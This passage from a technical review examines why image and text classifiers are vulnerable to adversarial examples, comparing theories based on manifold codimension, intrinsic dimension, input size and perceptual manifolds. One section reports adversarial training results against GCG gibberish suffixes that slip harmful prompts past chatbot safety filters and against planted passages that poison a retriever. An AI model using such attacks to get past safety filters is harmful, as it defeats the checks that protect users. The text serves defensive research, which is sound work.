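2. The average size of a Gaussian variable, ignoring its sign, is 0.80 times its standard deviation, which is 0.0144 here.
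3. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that lowers the output, the effects add up to 3,072 × 0.0144 × ε, or about 44ε.
4. The output reaches zero when ε is 1/44, or 0.023. That is about 6 of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

This pattern of shifts has a small component within the subspace. Removing that component changes a typical shift by about 8% and leaves the effect through w⊥ unchanged. If the signs were random, the effects of the shifts would mostly cancel, and the output would typically change by about 0.02 instead of 1. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail on a designed change of the same size.

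For an output margin m, the general formula is

ε ≈ m · √(π / (2(D − d)))

The exact value of d has little effect on ε. Raising d from 20 to 40 raises ε by 0.3%, and d would have to reach about 2,300 to double it. But in this formula d is the number of linear directions that the data span, not their intrinsic dimension. If the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that bends through all 3,072 directions, d would be 3,072 and training would constrain the weights in every direction.

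Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 linear directions cover 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so training changes the weights along them, but slowly. The linear calculation is therefore at best an approximation for such images.

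### Data scale, small initial weights and weight decay

The figure of 0.023 is for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the same images were stored as values from 0 to 255 and the classifier still had a margin of 1, a shift of 0.023 would be a small fraction of one brightness step. The required shift is proportional to the margin. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), a loss of 0.02 corresponds to a margin of 3.9, and so to a shift of 0.09.

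Smaller initial weights make the attack harder, because the required shift ε is inversely proportional to the weights' standard deviation. If the initial variance is 1/D² instead of 1/D, ε is 55 times larger, or about 1.26, which exceeds the range from black to white.

Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Gradient updates from the data counteract this shrinkage within the subspace but not in w⊥. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay parameter of 0.0005, w⊥ halves about every 14,000 steps and shrinks by a factor of 55 in about 80,000 steps. Neither remedy protects against changes within the subspace.

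### Two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. They trained only the first layer and fixed the output weights at ±1/√m. The part of each neuron's weight vector orthogonal to the data subspace again keeps its initial value.

They proved that, with high probability, the gradient of the output has an off-subspace part with a length between

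√(k(D − d) / (2mD)) and √(2k(D − d) / (mD))

where k is the number of neurons active for the input. If half the neurons are active, this gives between 0.50 and 1.00 for the small colour images. The corresponding length in the linear case is 1.00, so the two-layer network is about as exposed.

A large gradient does not guarantee that an attack will work, because the gradient may change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved that a single off-subspace direction can flip the answer for any input in the subspace. Only the sign and size of the change depend on the input. The proof requires D − d to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²D), which permits at most eight hidden neurons when D = 3,072 and d = 20. The bound on the size of the change is also loose. It averages about 0.8 per pixel value for an output of 1 when a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output in the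 opposite direction. Melamed and colleagues call the width condition a technical limitation of the proof. The theorem is more useful for showing what the change depends on than for predicting its size.

Experiments by Melamed and colleagues support the mechanism in a slightly deeper network. They trained three-layer networks on points from a sphere in 784 dimensions and on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, and divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors. Smaller starting weights made off-subspace and unrestricted attacks harder but hardly affected attacks within the subspace. The theorems cover only data on a flat subspace, and they leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

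### Covering the manifold but not the tube around it

A different argument works for curved manifolds and doesn't depend on the starting weights. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider the tube of all points within a distance ε of the manifold. A classifier that resists every change of length up to ε must be correct throughout this tube, which has D dimensions even though the manifold has only d.

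Suppose that training guarantees correct answers only within a ball of radius ε around each of n training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a manifold with d-dimensional volume V, these balls cover at most a share of the tube that is roughly

(2π / (D − d))^(d/2) · n · εᵈ / V

For the 72 turntable photographs, let ε be half the gap between neighbouring views, so that the balls just cover the loop. The balls then cover at most 2.3% of the tube. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, where a point is inside a ball only if it lies almost directly beside a training image. For a flat 20-dimensional sheet, a grid of balls just large enough to cover the sheet covers about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube around it.

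Poor coverage causes errors only if the classifier extrapolates badly, and some classifiers don't. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Moving an input perpendicular to a flat sheet adds the same amount to its squared distance from every point on the sheet, so its nearest training point on that sheet doesn't change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two parallel sheets, a method that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls around the training points needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier for the same robustness, or 1,024 times as many when d is 20.

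They tested this on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, using 1,000 training points per circle, and added coordinates that were always zero. As the codimension rose to 500, networks became steadily easier to attack, although the circles were no closer together. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled nearly all the adversarial examples correctly, but the attacks had targeted the networks. Because the extra coordinates were always zero, the networks' first-layer weights for them received no gradient, so the untrained weights that Melamed and colleagues describe could account for the entire loss of robustness.

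Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured whether the attacks point off the circles. In codimension 1, 88% of the changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, compared with about 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% were, compared with over 99.9% of random directions. So only the low-codimension results show that attacks point off the manifold more often than random directions do.

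Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked versions of its training images, should help because those versions vary off the manifold. But when the data lay on two parallel squares, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell could still find adversarial examples smaller than the changes used in training, and these became easier to find as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but the network was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using 450 points.

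### When the off-manifold weights are trained

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that random starting weights are not the root cause. If training on the logistic loss continues indefinitely, the trained weights grow without limit and the untrained ones become negligible in comparison. This is correct, but the process is slow. In the linear example, raising the required shift from 0.023 to 1 would take a margin of 44, which corresponds to a loss below 10⁻¹⁹, and ordinary training stops far earlier.

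Their own explanation applies even at convergence. In their model, the data form k clusters, each with d dimensions that carry the signal. Each cluster also has its own random offset, with variance τ² in each of the D coordinates. Every point in a cluster shares the same offset, so a network can use it as a clue to the label. Training therefore gives the network weights in directions that carry no signal. An attacker can change the network's answer by moving the input in those directions, without altering any of the d meaningful variables.

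For a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues proved that a typical point has a successful off-manifold change with a length of at most the order of

d / (c · √(k(D − d)τ²))

where c is the share of clusters with the rarer label. The largest shift in any single coordinate is at most of the order of

d · √(2 log(2(D − d))) / (c(D − d)τ)

If τ² is proportional to d/D, the bound on an attack's length levels off as D grows, while the bound on its largest shift falls towards zero. Off-manifold attacks have an advantage when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, but not when it applies to length, because the length bound for attacks within the manifold is similar or slightly smaller.

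The theorem assumes that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to each other and lie at a distance of √d from the origin, with limited spread and noise around them. For two clusters, it also requires (D − d)τ² to be above about 2,900 and τ² to be at most on the order of d/D, so d probably has to be in the thousands. Haldar and colleagues describe the requirement on (D − d)τ² as mild, but estimates of d for photographs are usually a few dozen, and their own simulations use a d of 100. The experiments are therefore better evidence about real images than the theorem is.

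The first simulation fixed d at 100 and raised D. The attack strengths needed to cut accuracy to 10% followed the predicted pattern, and unrestricted attacks moved increasingly off the manifold. Smaller starting weights or weight decay helped only slightly, which supports the paper's claim that untrained weights are not the only cause.

They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises D without changing the distances between images. The networks became easier to fool, and the length required to fool them levelled off as predicted. In another test, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images with 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. D rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while the TwoNN estimate rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. The networks trained on higher-resolution images were more vulnerable.

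### Vulnerability that grows with intrinsic dimension

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues argue in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2016) that a higher local intrinsic dimension makes nearest-neighbour classifiers easier to subvert. In *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), they examine the same question for search systems that rank stored items by their distance from a query.

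Suppose an attacker wants to turn a query's b-th nearest neighbour into its a-th nearest. Because neighbour counts grow like rᵈ, the a-th neighbour is typically (a/b)^(1/d) times as far away as the b-th. Moving the b-th neighbour straight towards the query by the difference, as a share of its original distance, takes

1 − (a/b)^(1/d)

To make a point's 100th-nearest neighbour its nearest, the attacker must move that neighbour 37% of the way to the point when the intrinsic dimension is 10, 21% when it is 20 and 11% when it is 40. The formula doesn't include the ambient dimension.

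*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) corrected one part of this result. Amsaleg and colleagues had stated that any change slightly larger than the formula's value is certain to succeed. Furon showed that the required change varies from case to case and derived its distribution for very large data sets. In the example, a change of exactly the formula's size succeeds about 37% of the time, whatever d is. The distribution closely matched six large data sets, including four with a billion points each.

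Most of these datasets contained representations or other image descriptors rather than raw pixels. For CIFAR and ImageNet, for example, each point was a vector of 2,048 neural network activations. The attack also changes the vector directly, which is easier than finding an image that produces the changed vector.

The formula gives a relative distance, and the absolute distance can behave differently. For a query at the centre of a ball of radius 1 that contains 10,000 evenly spread points, the 100th neighbour must move about 0.09 to become the nearest when d is 2, 0.16 when d is 20 and 0.10 when d is 40. The distance peaks at 0.25 between 6 and 7 dimensions, so raising the dimension can make the attack harder in absolute terms before making it easier.

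### Opposite predictions for the same change

Suppose that D stays at 3,072 and d doubles from 20 to 40. The codimension falls by less than 1%, so an argument based on codimension predicts slightly more robustness. The formula for nearest neighbours predicts that the relative change needed will fall by almost half. These predictions are compatible because they concern different classifiers and different attacks. Haldar and colleagues study trained networks and changes that leave the data manifold. Amsaleg and colleagues study neighbour rankings and moves directly from one data point towards another, which stay on the manifold where it is flat.

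In the linear example, the smaller codimension raises the required shift by only 0.3%. Haldar and colleagues' bound on length rises by about 42% when τ² is d/D, but nearly all of that comes from their assumption that cluster centres lie √d from the origin, which moves the classes in their model further apart as d rises.

Their second simulation has this problem. They fixed D at 2,000, raised d and attributed the resulting increase in the networks' robustness to the additional on-manifold information. But quadrupling d also roughly doubled the distance between cluster centres, and larger gaps between classes would make attacks harder regardless of the codimension.

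Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's coverage result predicts the reverse. If d doubles from 20 to 40 in the grid example, the covered share of the tube falls from about 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻³⁴, even though the codimension is smaller. Coverage depends much more strongly on d than on codimension, so "high codimension" doesn't fully summarize their argument.

### Input dimension and the attacker's free directions

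A rival explanation does not involve the manifold. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that, for many standard architectures at initialisation, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates grows like √D. The shift needed in each pixel value to change the output by a given amount therefore shrinks like 1/√D. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example, where the sum was 44, but it applies to every direction, not only those off the data. In their experiments the dependence on D persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

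*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) asks instead how many directions the attacker can use. If the attacker is confined to a subspace V of the input space X, success depends on

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q)

where ε is the permitted size of the change. The exponent 1/q is 1/2 when the limit is on total length and 1 when it is on each pixel value. The experiments used 10,000 ImageNet images, and attacks confined to a few directions were difficult even with a large ε.

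The formula suggests that off-manifold attacks may succeed simply because nearly all directions are off the manifold. An attacker limited to 20 random directions out of 3,072 needs a change about 12 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, while one limited to 3,052 random directions needs a change only 0.3% longer. The MNIST borders also fit this explanation, provided the attacker can alter the border pixels.

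A larger input doesn't have to make a classifier more vulnerable. Suppose we replace every pixel with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, and the classifier first averages each block. The shift needed per pixel value is then the same as for the original image, although D is four times larger. But ordinary training may not produce this classifier. The pixels in a block never differ in the training data, so a linear classifier's weights for those differences keep their random starting values. With those random weights, the required shift in the linear example would fall from 0.023 to about 0.011. This supports the argument about unconstrained directions, because the larger input does harm only through directions in which the data never vary.

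Another group of theories relies on concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is relatively close to any region that fills at least half the volume. If each class were spread fairly evenly through the cube, most images would therefore be close to a region with a different label, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by estimating the volume of a box around each image class. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the input dimension D grew, so the theory guarantees nothing for realistic changes to an image. The exact volumes are uncertain because they had to create at least 30,000 altered copies per class to compute them, but one would expect a low-dimensional class to fill very little of the cube.

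In one study, researchers trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels per side. Higher-resolution images were easier to attack. For the most robust network at each resolution, the researchers measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 23 for the generated pictures. The typical change per pixel value is the square root of this, so it fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. A 1/√D rule, where D is the number of pixel values, predicts a fall by a factor of 6.25, so the effect was in the predicted direction but weaker.

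The number of inputs to the network cannot explain all of this. One architecture used a fixed, pre-trained image encoder (CLIP) that received every image at 224 by 224 pixels, yet the mean squared change it tolerated on food photographs still fell by a factor of 6.5. Higher resolution also adds fine detail, which the classifier may learn to rely on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the architecture.

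| Account | Classifier | If d rises and D is fixed | If D rises and d is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights (Melamed and colleagues) | Two-layer network, finite training | Very slightly harder to attack | Smaller shift per pixel value |
| Coverage of the tube (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell) | Any method that guarantees only balls around the data | Much less of the tube covered | Less of the tube covered |
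| Dimension gap (Haldar and colleagues) | Two-layer network at convergence | Harder to attack, mainly because classes move apart | Smaller shift per pixel value |
| Local intrinsic dimension (Amsaleg and colleagues) | Nearest neighbours | Smaller relative change | No effect |
| Input dimension (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | Standard networks | No effect | Smaller shift per pixel value |

### An experiment to separate them

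Most of the experiments raise the input dimension D while the intrinsic dimension d stays roughly the same. D and the codimension, D − d, then rise by almost the same amount, so the results can't show which one matters. A better test would use artificial data and vary d and D separately, with D small enough that changing d substantially changes the codimension. With D at 200, for instance, raising d from 10 to 150 cuts the codimension from 190 to 50.

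The experiment would have to keep the distance between the classes and the overall spread of the data constant. It should vary the number of linear directions the data span separately from d, because the argument about untrained weights depends on that number. The spacing between training points is harder to control, since a fixed number of points becomes sparser as d rises. The experiment would therefore need one version with a fixed number of points and another with fixed spacing, at least for the lower values of d.

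The next step would be to train a nearest-neighbour classifier and two copies of the same network on each data set, one copy with ordinary starting weights and one with very small ones. If untrained weights make networks vulnerable to off-manifold changes, raising d from 10 to 150 in flat data should roughly double the off-manifold change needed to fool the network with ordinary starting weights, while the one with very small weights should resist such changes at every d. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the same increase in d should reduce the relative change in distance that moves the 100th neighbour into first place from 37% to 3%.

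To test whether off-manifold directions are special, an experimenter could limit an attack to 10 directions, chosen off the manifold, along it or at random. If only the number of directions matters, all three attacks should need changes to the input of about the same length.

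## Where adversarial examples lie in trained image classifiers

Training constrains a classifier only weakly in directions that lead off the data manifold, so adversarial examples may lie there. They may also lie on the manifold, at points that the classifier gets wrong. Telling these cases apart requires either artificial data with a known manifold or a good approximation to the manifold of real images.

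### Errors on the manifold

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses artificial data from two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. Each sphere has intrinsic dimension 499 and codimension 1.

Gilmer and colleagues trained their first network, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, on 50 million different points. It then classified 20 million new points, half from each sphere, without error. To search for errors more directly, they designed an attack that stays on the manifold. Each step moves a point in the direction that raises the network's loss, then rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its correct label doesn't change.

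The attack found errors close to randomly chosen points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors are adversarial examples that lie exactly on the data manifold.

Errors can be rare and still lie close to most points because of how volume is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. Suppose all the misclassified points form a single cap around one pole, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from the other points on average. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, a random point's coordinate along the axis through that pole has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at 0.104. Most points have a coordinate near zero, so they lie only about 0.10 from the cap.

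Gilmer and colleagues proved that, whatever the model, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

z / √n

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the limit is 0.23, not far above the 0.18 they measured. They also trained 60 networks with three architectures and different amounts of data, and the distances were always close to the limit.

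One of these architectures can be almost perfectly accurate and still misclassify points along most axes. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per axis, and it separates the spheres perfectly if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the point towards the axis with the worst coefficient.

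But the errors were avoidable. With unlimited training data, the same architecture learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier for the same spheres that is nearly perfect under attack and needs only a modest amount of data. It links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41. Random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so they form one tightly linked group. Those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, so they stay isolated.

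The effect also depends on a high intrinsic dimension. On a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the formula gives a limit of about 0.5 for a 1% error rate. In the experiments, the attack found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions, although that doesn't prove there were none. Estimates of intrinsic dimension for photographs are usually a few dozen, so the sphere results show that on-manifold adversarial examples can exist, but not that they are common among photographs.

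### Searching an approximate image manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for adversarial examples that lie on the manifold of image data. When they didn't know the true manifold, they approximated it with a VAE-GAN, a generative model that turns a short code into an image. Changing the code slightly produces another image the model can generate, so an attacker who changes only the code stays on the approximate manifold.

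Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples, for which the attacker may change any pixel, leave the manifold, but they also found adversarial examples on it. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data source could have produced and that the classifier gets wrong, so it is essentially a difficult test image. Consistent with this, robustness to on-manifold attacks was closely related to accuracy on new images, and training on such examples improved this accuracy. For a fixed model, better accuracy on new images did not reduce robustness to ordinary attacks.

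The on-manifold result depends on how well the generated images approximate the true manifold. A generated image may lie slightly off it, and a large enough change to the code can turn one object into another, in which case the classifier's prediction should change.

The result for ordinary attacks is less informative than it seems, because almost any unrestricted change to an image will move it off the manifold.

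### Distance from the manifold at each layer

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises image models' robustness by about 40% but lowers their ordinary accuracy by about 8%. Language encoders, which turn a passage into a representation for tasks such as classification, gain less robustness but lose no accuracy. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, attribute the difference to where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold. They argue that training on examples that lie off the manifold improves robustness, while training on those that lie on it improves accuracy on new data.

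They described their measurements in an earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024). For each layer of a network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the representations of the training data and rescale them to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. Find their principal directions, and keep the smallest number k that reconstructs the data to within a chosen error.
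3. Compute the representation of an adversarial example and remove the part that lies along those k directions. The length of what remains is the projection error.

An example counts as off-manifold at a layer if its projection error exceeds a chosen threshold. Altinisik and colleagues also used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's representations, and divided the estimate by the number of activations. They expected projection error to be large where this normalised dimension is low, because an attack can then move in more directions that lead off the manifold.

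The study covered two language encoders (BERT and RoBERTa), three image classifiers (VGG-13 and two vision transformers) and three decoders (LLaMA-2-7b, Vicuna and Mistral-7b). Decoders are language models that generate text one token at a time. In the encoders, the projection error rose steadily with depth and the normalised dimension fell. In the image classifiers and decoders, the projection error was highest in the early layers and the normalised dimension rose with depth.

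In most of the image classifiers and decoders, the error peaked a few layers after the first. Altinisik and colleagues suggest this is because they measured the representation of a single token. That token starts from a fixed value and only gradually takes in information from the rest of the input, so an attack needs several layers to affect it. In VGG-13, whose representations come directly from the whole image, the error was highest at the first layer.

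The projection error measures distance to a flat subspace, which can differ greatly from distance to a curved manifold. If the data form a circle, for example, k is 2 and the centre of the circle has a projection error of zero, although it lies one radius away from every data point. The method therefore misses adversarial examples that are off the manifold but within its linear span.

The normalised dimension also depends on both the estimated dimension and the number of activations in a layer. In convolutional networks such as VGG-13, the estimate rises and then falls with depth, but the number of activations shrinks, so the ratio increases, as Altinisik and colleagues note. In the transformers, every layer has the same number of activations, so the ratio follows the estimate.

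The difference between encoders and decoders may also come from the attacks. Altinisik and colleagues attacked the encoders with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones and keeps the meaning close to the original, and the decoders with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens that usually reads as gibberish. Gibberish would probably produce unusual representations in either architecture, so the projection errors of the two groups aren't directly comparable. The choice of attack doesn't affect the dimension estimates, which come from unaltered text.

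### Choosing the layer to attack in training

Altinisik and colleagues used these measurements to design a training method called SMAAT. It trains the network to give the right answer even when the representation at the layer with the lowest normalised dimension is altered. Standard adversarial training alters the input instead. If several layers share the lowest value, SMAAT uses the last of them so that there are fewer layers to compute at each step of the attack.

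In the encoders, this was always the last layer, so SMAAT froze the rest of the network, altered the final representation and trained only the small classifier after it. In the image classifiers and decoders it was the first layer, so SMAAT is the same as standard adversarial training there. The study therefore offers an explanation for image classifiers but no new method.

The table compares ordinary training, a method that alters the first layer (FreeLB++) and SMAAT. For text classifiers, it gives the average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks. For safety filters, which flag harmful prompts before a chatbot answers them, it gives the share of harmful prompts flagged despite a GCG suffix. For a retriever, which finds passages for a language model to use, it gives the share of queries with none of the attacker's passages in the top ten.

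| Model and task | Ordinary training | First layer altered | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| BERT, film reviews | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 30.5% | 55.8% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 3.8% | 18.1% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 15.7% | 39.9% | 82.6% |
| BERT, safety filter (AdvBench) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
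| BERT, safety filter (HH-RLHF) | 26.4% | 48.5% | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa, safety filter (HH-RLHF) | 0.3% | 34.0% | 96.8% |
| Contriever, 10 planted passages | 46.0% | 75.2% | 99.5% |
| Contriever, 50 planted passages | 26.1% | 51.7% | 85.7% |

Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. It fell by at most half a percentage point for the text classifiers, and the retriever's success rate on unaltered data fell from 36.4% to 34.9%. SMAAT's advantage over the first-layer method was much smaller on AdvGLUE, a benchmark that combines 17 kinds of attack on text, at about 2.5 percentage points for both BERT and RoBERTa.

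The two versions of the study give different figures for how much GPU time SMAAT saves. In the 2024 version, SMAAT needs 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, consistent with the claim there that training is about three times faster. In the 2025 abstract, SMAAT cuts GPU time by 25–33%.

These results don't establish that low dimension caused the improvement. When Altinisik and colleagues applied adversarial training to different layers of BERT, robustness rose with depth. But BERT's deeper layers also have lower dimension and are closer to the output, so depth, dimension or closeness to the output could be responsible. Altering the last layer of a vision transformer or of LLaMA-2, where the normalised dimension is high, gave about the same robustness as ordinary training, so closeness to the output is not enough to improve robustness. But this comparison is between different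 architectures doing different tasks. A stronger test would change the dimension of a layer within a single architecture.

### Sampling the inputs a network accepts

An attack that makes a classifier label a dog "cat" has to move the image into the set of inputs that the classifier accepts as cats. The shape of this set may matter as much as the shape of the data manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study its high-confidence part, the perceptual manifold. For a class c, they define it as all images x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for which

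p(c | x) > 0.9

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class.

To sample from this set, they start with an image of pure noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most increases log p(c | x), clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1, and stop as soon as p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. They repeat this from up to a million random starting images and apply the participation ratio and TwoNN to the resulting points.

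The first network Salvatore and colleagues studied was a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The participation ratio of its perceptual manifolds was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. TwoNN estimated a dimension of at least 500 for the network's manifolds and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues treat the network's TwoNN estimates as lower bounds because the method underestimates high dimensions, and they were still rising at a million samples.

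They then tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they counted an image as accepted if its similarity to a caption was at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. This threshold is strict, as real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25.

For images at CLIP's full input size, the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, both for meaningful captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a control caption of random letters ("kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg"). The accepted images looked like noise in both cases, so the high dimension does not reflect how varied bedrooms are.

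| Images | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by CLIP as "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Real photographs, one LSUN scene type | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
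| Accepted by CLIP, any caption tested | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Accepted by a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that a network gives the label "cat" with high confidence to exponentially many images that no human would call cats. On this account, adversarial examples exist because sets this large contain points close to every image. This doesn't require adversarial examples to lie off the data manifold, so the account is compatible with the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues.

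### Robust accuracy across 18 networks

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and these manifolds should lie farther from a typical image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. Both dimension estimates fell as robust accuracy rose, although the networks were not trained to reduce them. The average squared distance from a noise image to the accepted image the search found rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones.

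The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. In most networks the accepted images looked like noise, but a few classes in the most robust ones produced recognisable pictures. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these classes were horses (participation ratio 140), dogs (133) and deer (80). A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable pictures, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore resist a substantial share of attacks even when at least one of its perceptual manifolds has nearly the highest possible participation ratio.

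ImageNet networks showed the same trends, with a confidence threshold of 0.8 and the participation ratio as the only measure of dimension. Samples from the most robust networks contained textures and parts of objects.

### The distance formula

Salvatore and colleagues also derive how distance should depend on dimension in a simple model. They replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

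(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The difference between two independent random pixel values has variance 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. The second term covers the d directions within the ellipsoid. A random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre in those directions, and the term is the square of the amount by which this distance exceeds the ellipsoid's radius.

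For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid in the space of small colour images, the first term is 509 and the second is zero. The total is almost the same as the expected squared distance between two random images, 512. When d is 3,072, only the second term remains. Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii evenly from 6 to 30, so R is 19.3 and the formula gives about 11, but they report about 50. The formula gives a lower value because it approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere, which leaves out how close the surface is to the centre along the shorter axes. Using the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, close to their simulated value.

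Neither value is small enough to explain adversarial examples. The attacks in the robust accuracy benchmark may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the squared length of the change is at most 3.0. In this model, even an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 directions is usually too far away for these attacks to reach. The formula shows that distance falls as dimension rises, but not that a dimension of 3,060 makes a network vulnerable to attacks of this size.

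### The true dimension of an accepted set

The conclusion that networks become robust by reducing the dimension of their perceptual manifolds is open to several objections. These objections come from an analysis of the method, not from published findings.

A network's output changes continuously with its input. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.95 for "cat", it also gives every sufficiently close image a probability above 0.9. The set of accepted images therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional region around each of its members, so its true intrinsic dimension is 3,072. This holds for every network that accepts any images, whatever its robust accuracy. It also holds for the CLIP sets, except for images exactly at the similarity threshold.

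A robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube around the data, so its class regions need some thickness in every direction and can't be only 20-dimensional. The tube doesn't have to lie in the perceptual manifold, because the network can classify an input correctly with confidence below 0.9.

The estimates of 250 and 3,060 must therefore describe how the samples spread out, which could still be informative. Like the strip of paper in the earlier example, a robust network's set might be wide in some directions (here a few hundred) and narrow in the rest. Its volume would then depend on the widths as well as the number of directions. But this interpretation requires the samples to be representative of the set, and there is reason to doubt that.

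### Samples that stay close to noise

The search starts from noise and stops at the first accepted image. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough, so the result is still almost pure noise. Noise varies independently in every pixel value, so it has the highest possible participation ratio regardless of the network.

The published figures match this explanation closely. The participation ratio of N independent noise images is about

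1 / (1/D + 1/N)

For a million images with D = 3,072, this gives 3,063, close to the figure of about 3,060 for the standard network's perceptual manifolds. For images with 150,528 values, it gives about 131,000, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000 for the standard ImageNet network. CLIP's figure is slightly higher, at over 135,000, and matching it would take about 1.3 million independent noise images. A rough calculation for TwoNN gives between 450 and 500 for a million small noise images, similar to the standard network's 500.

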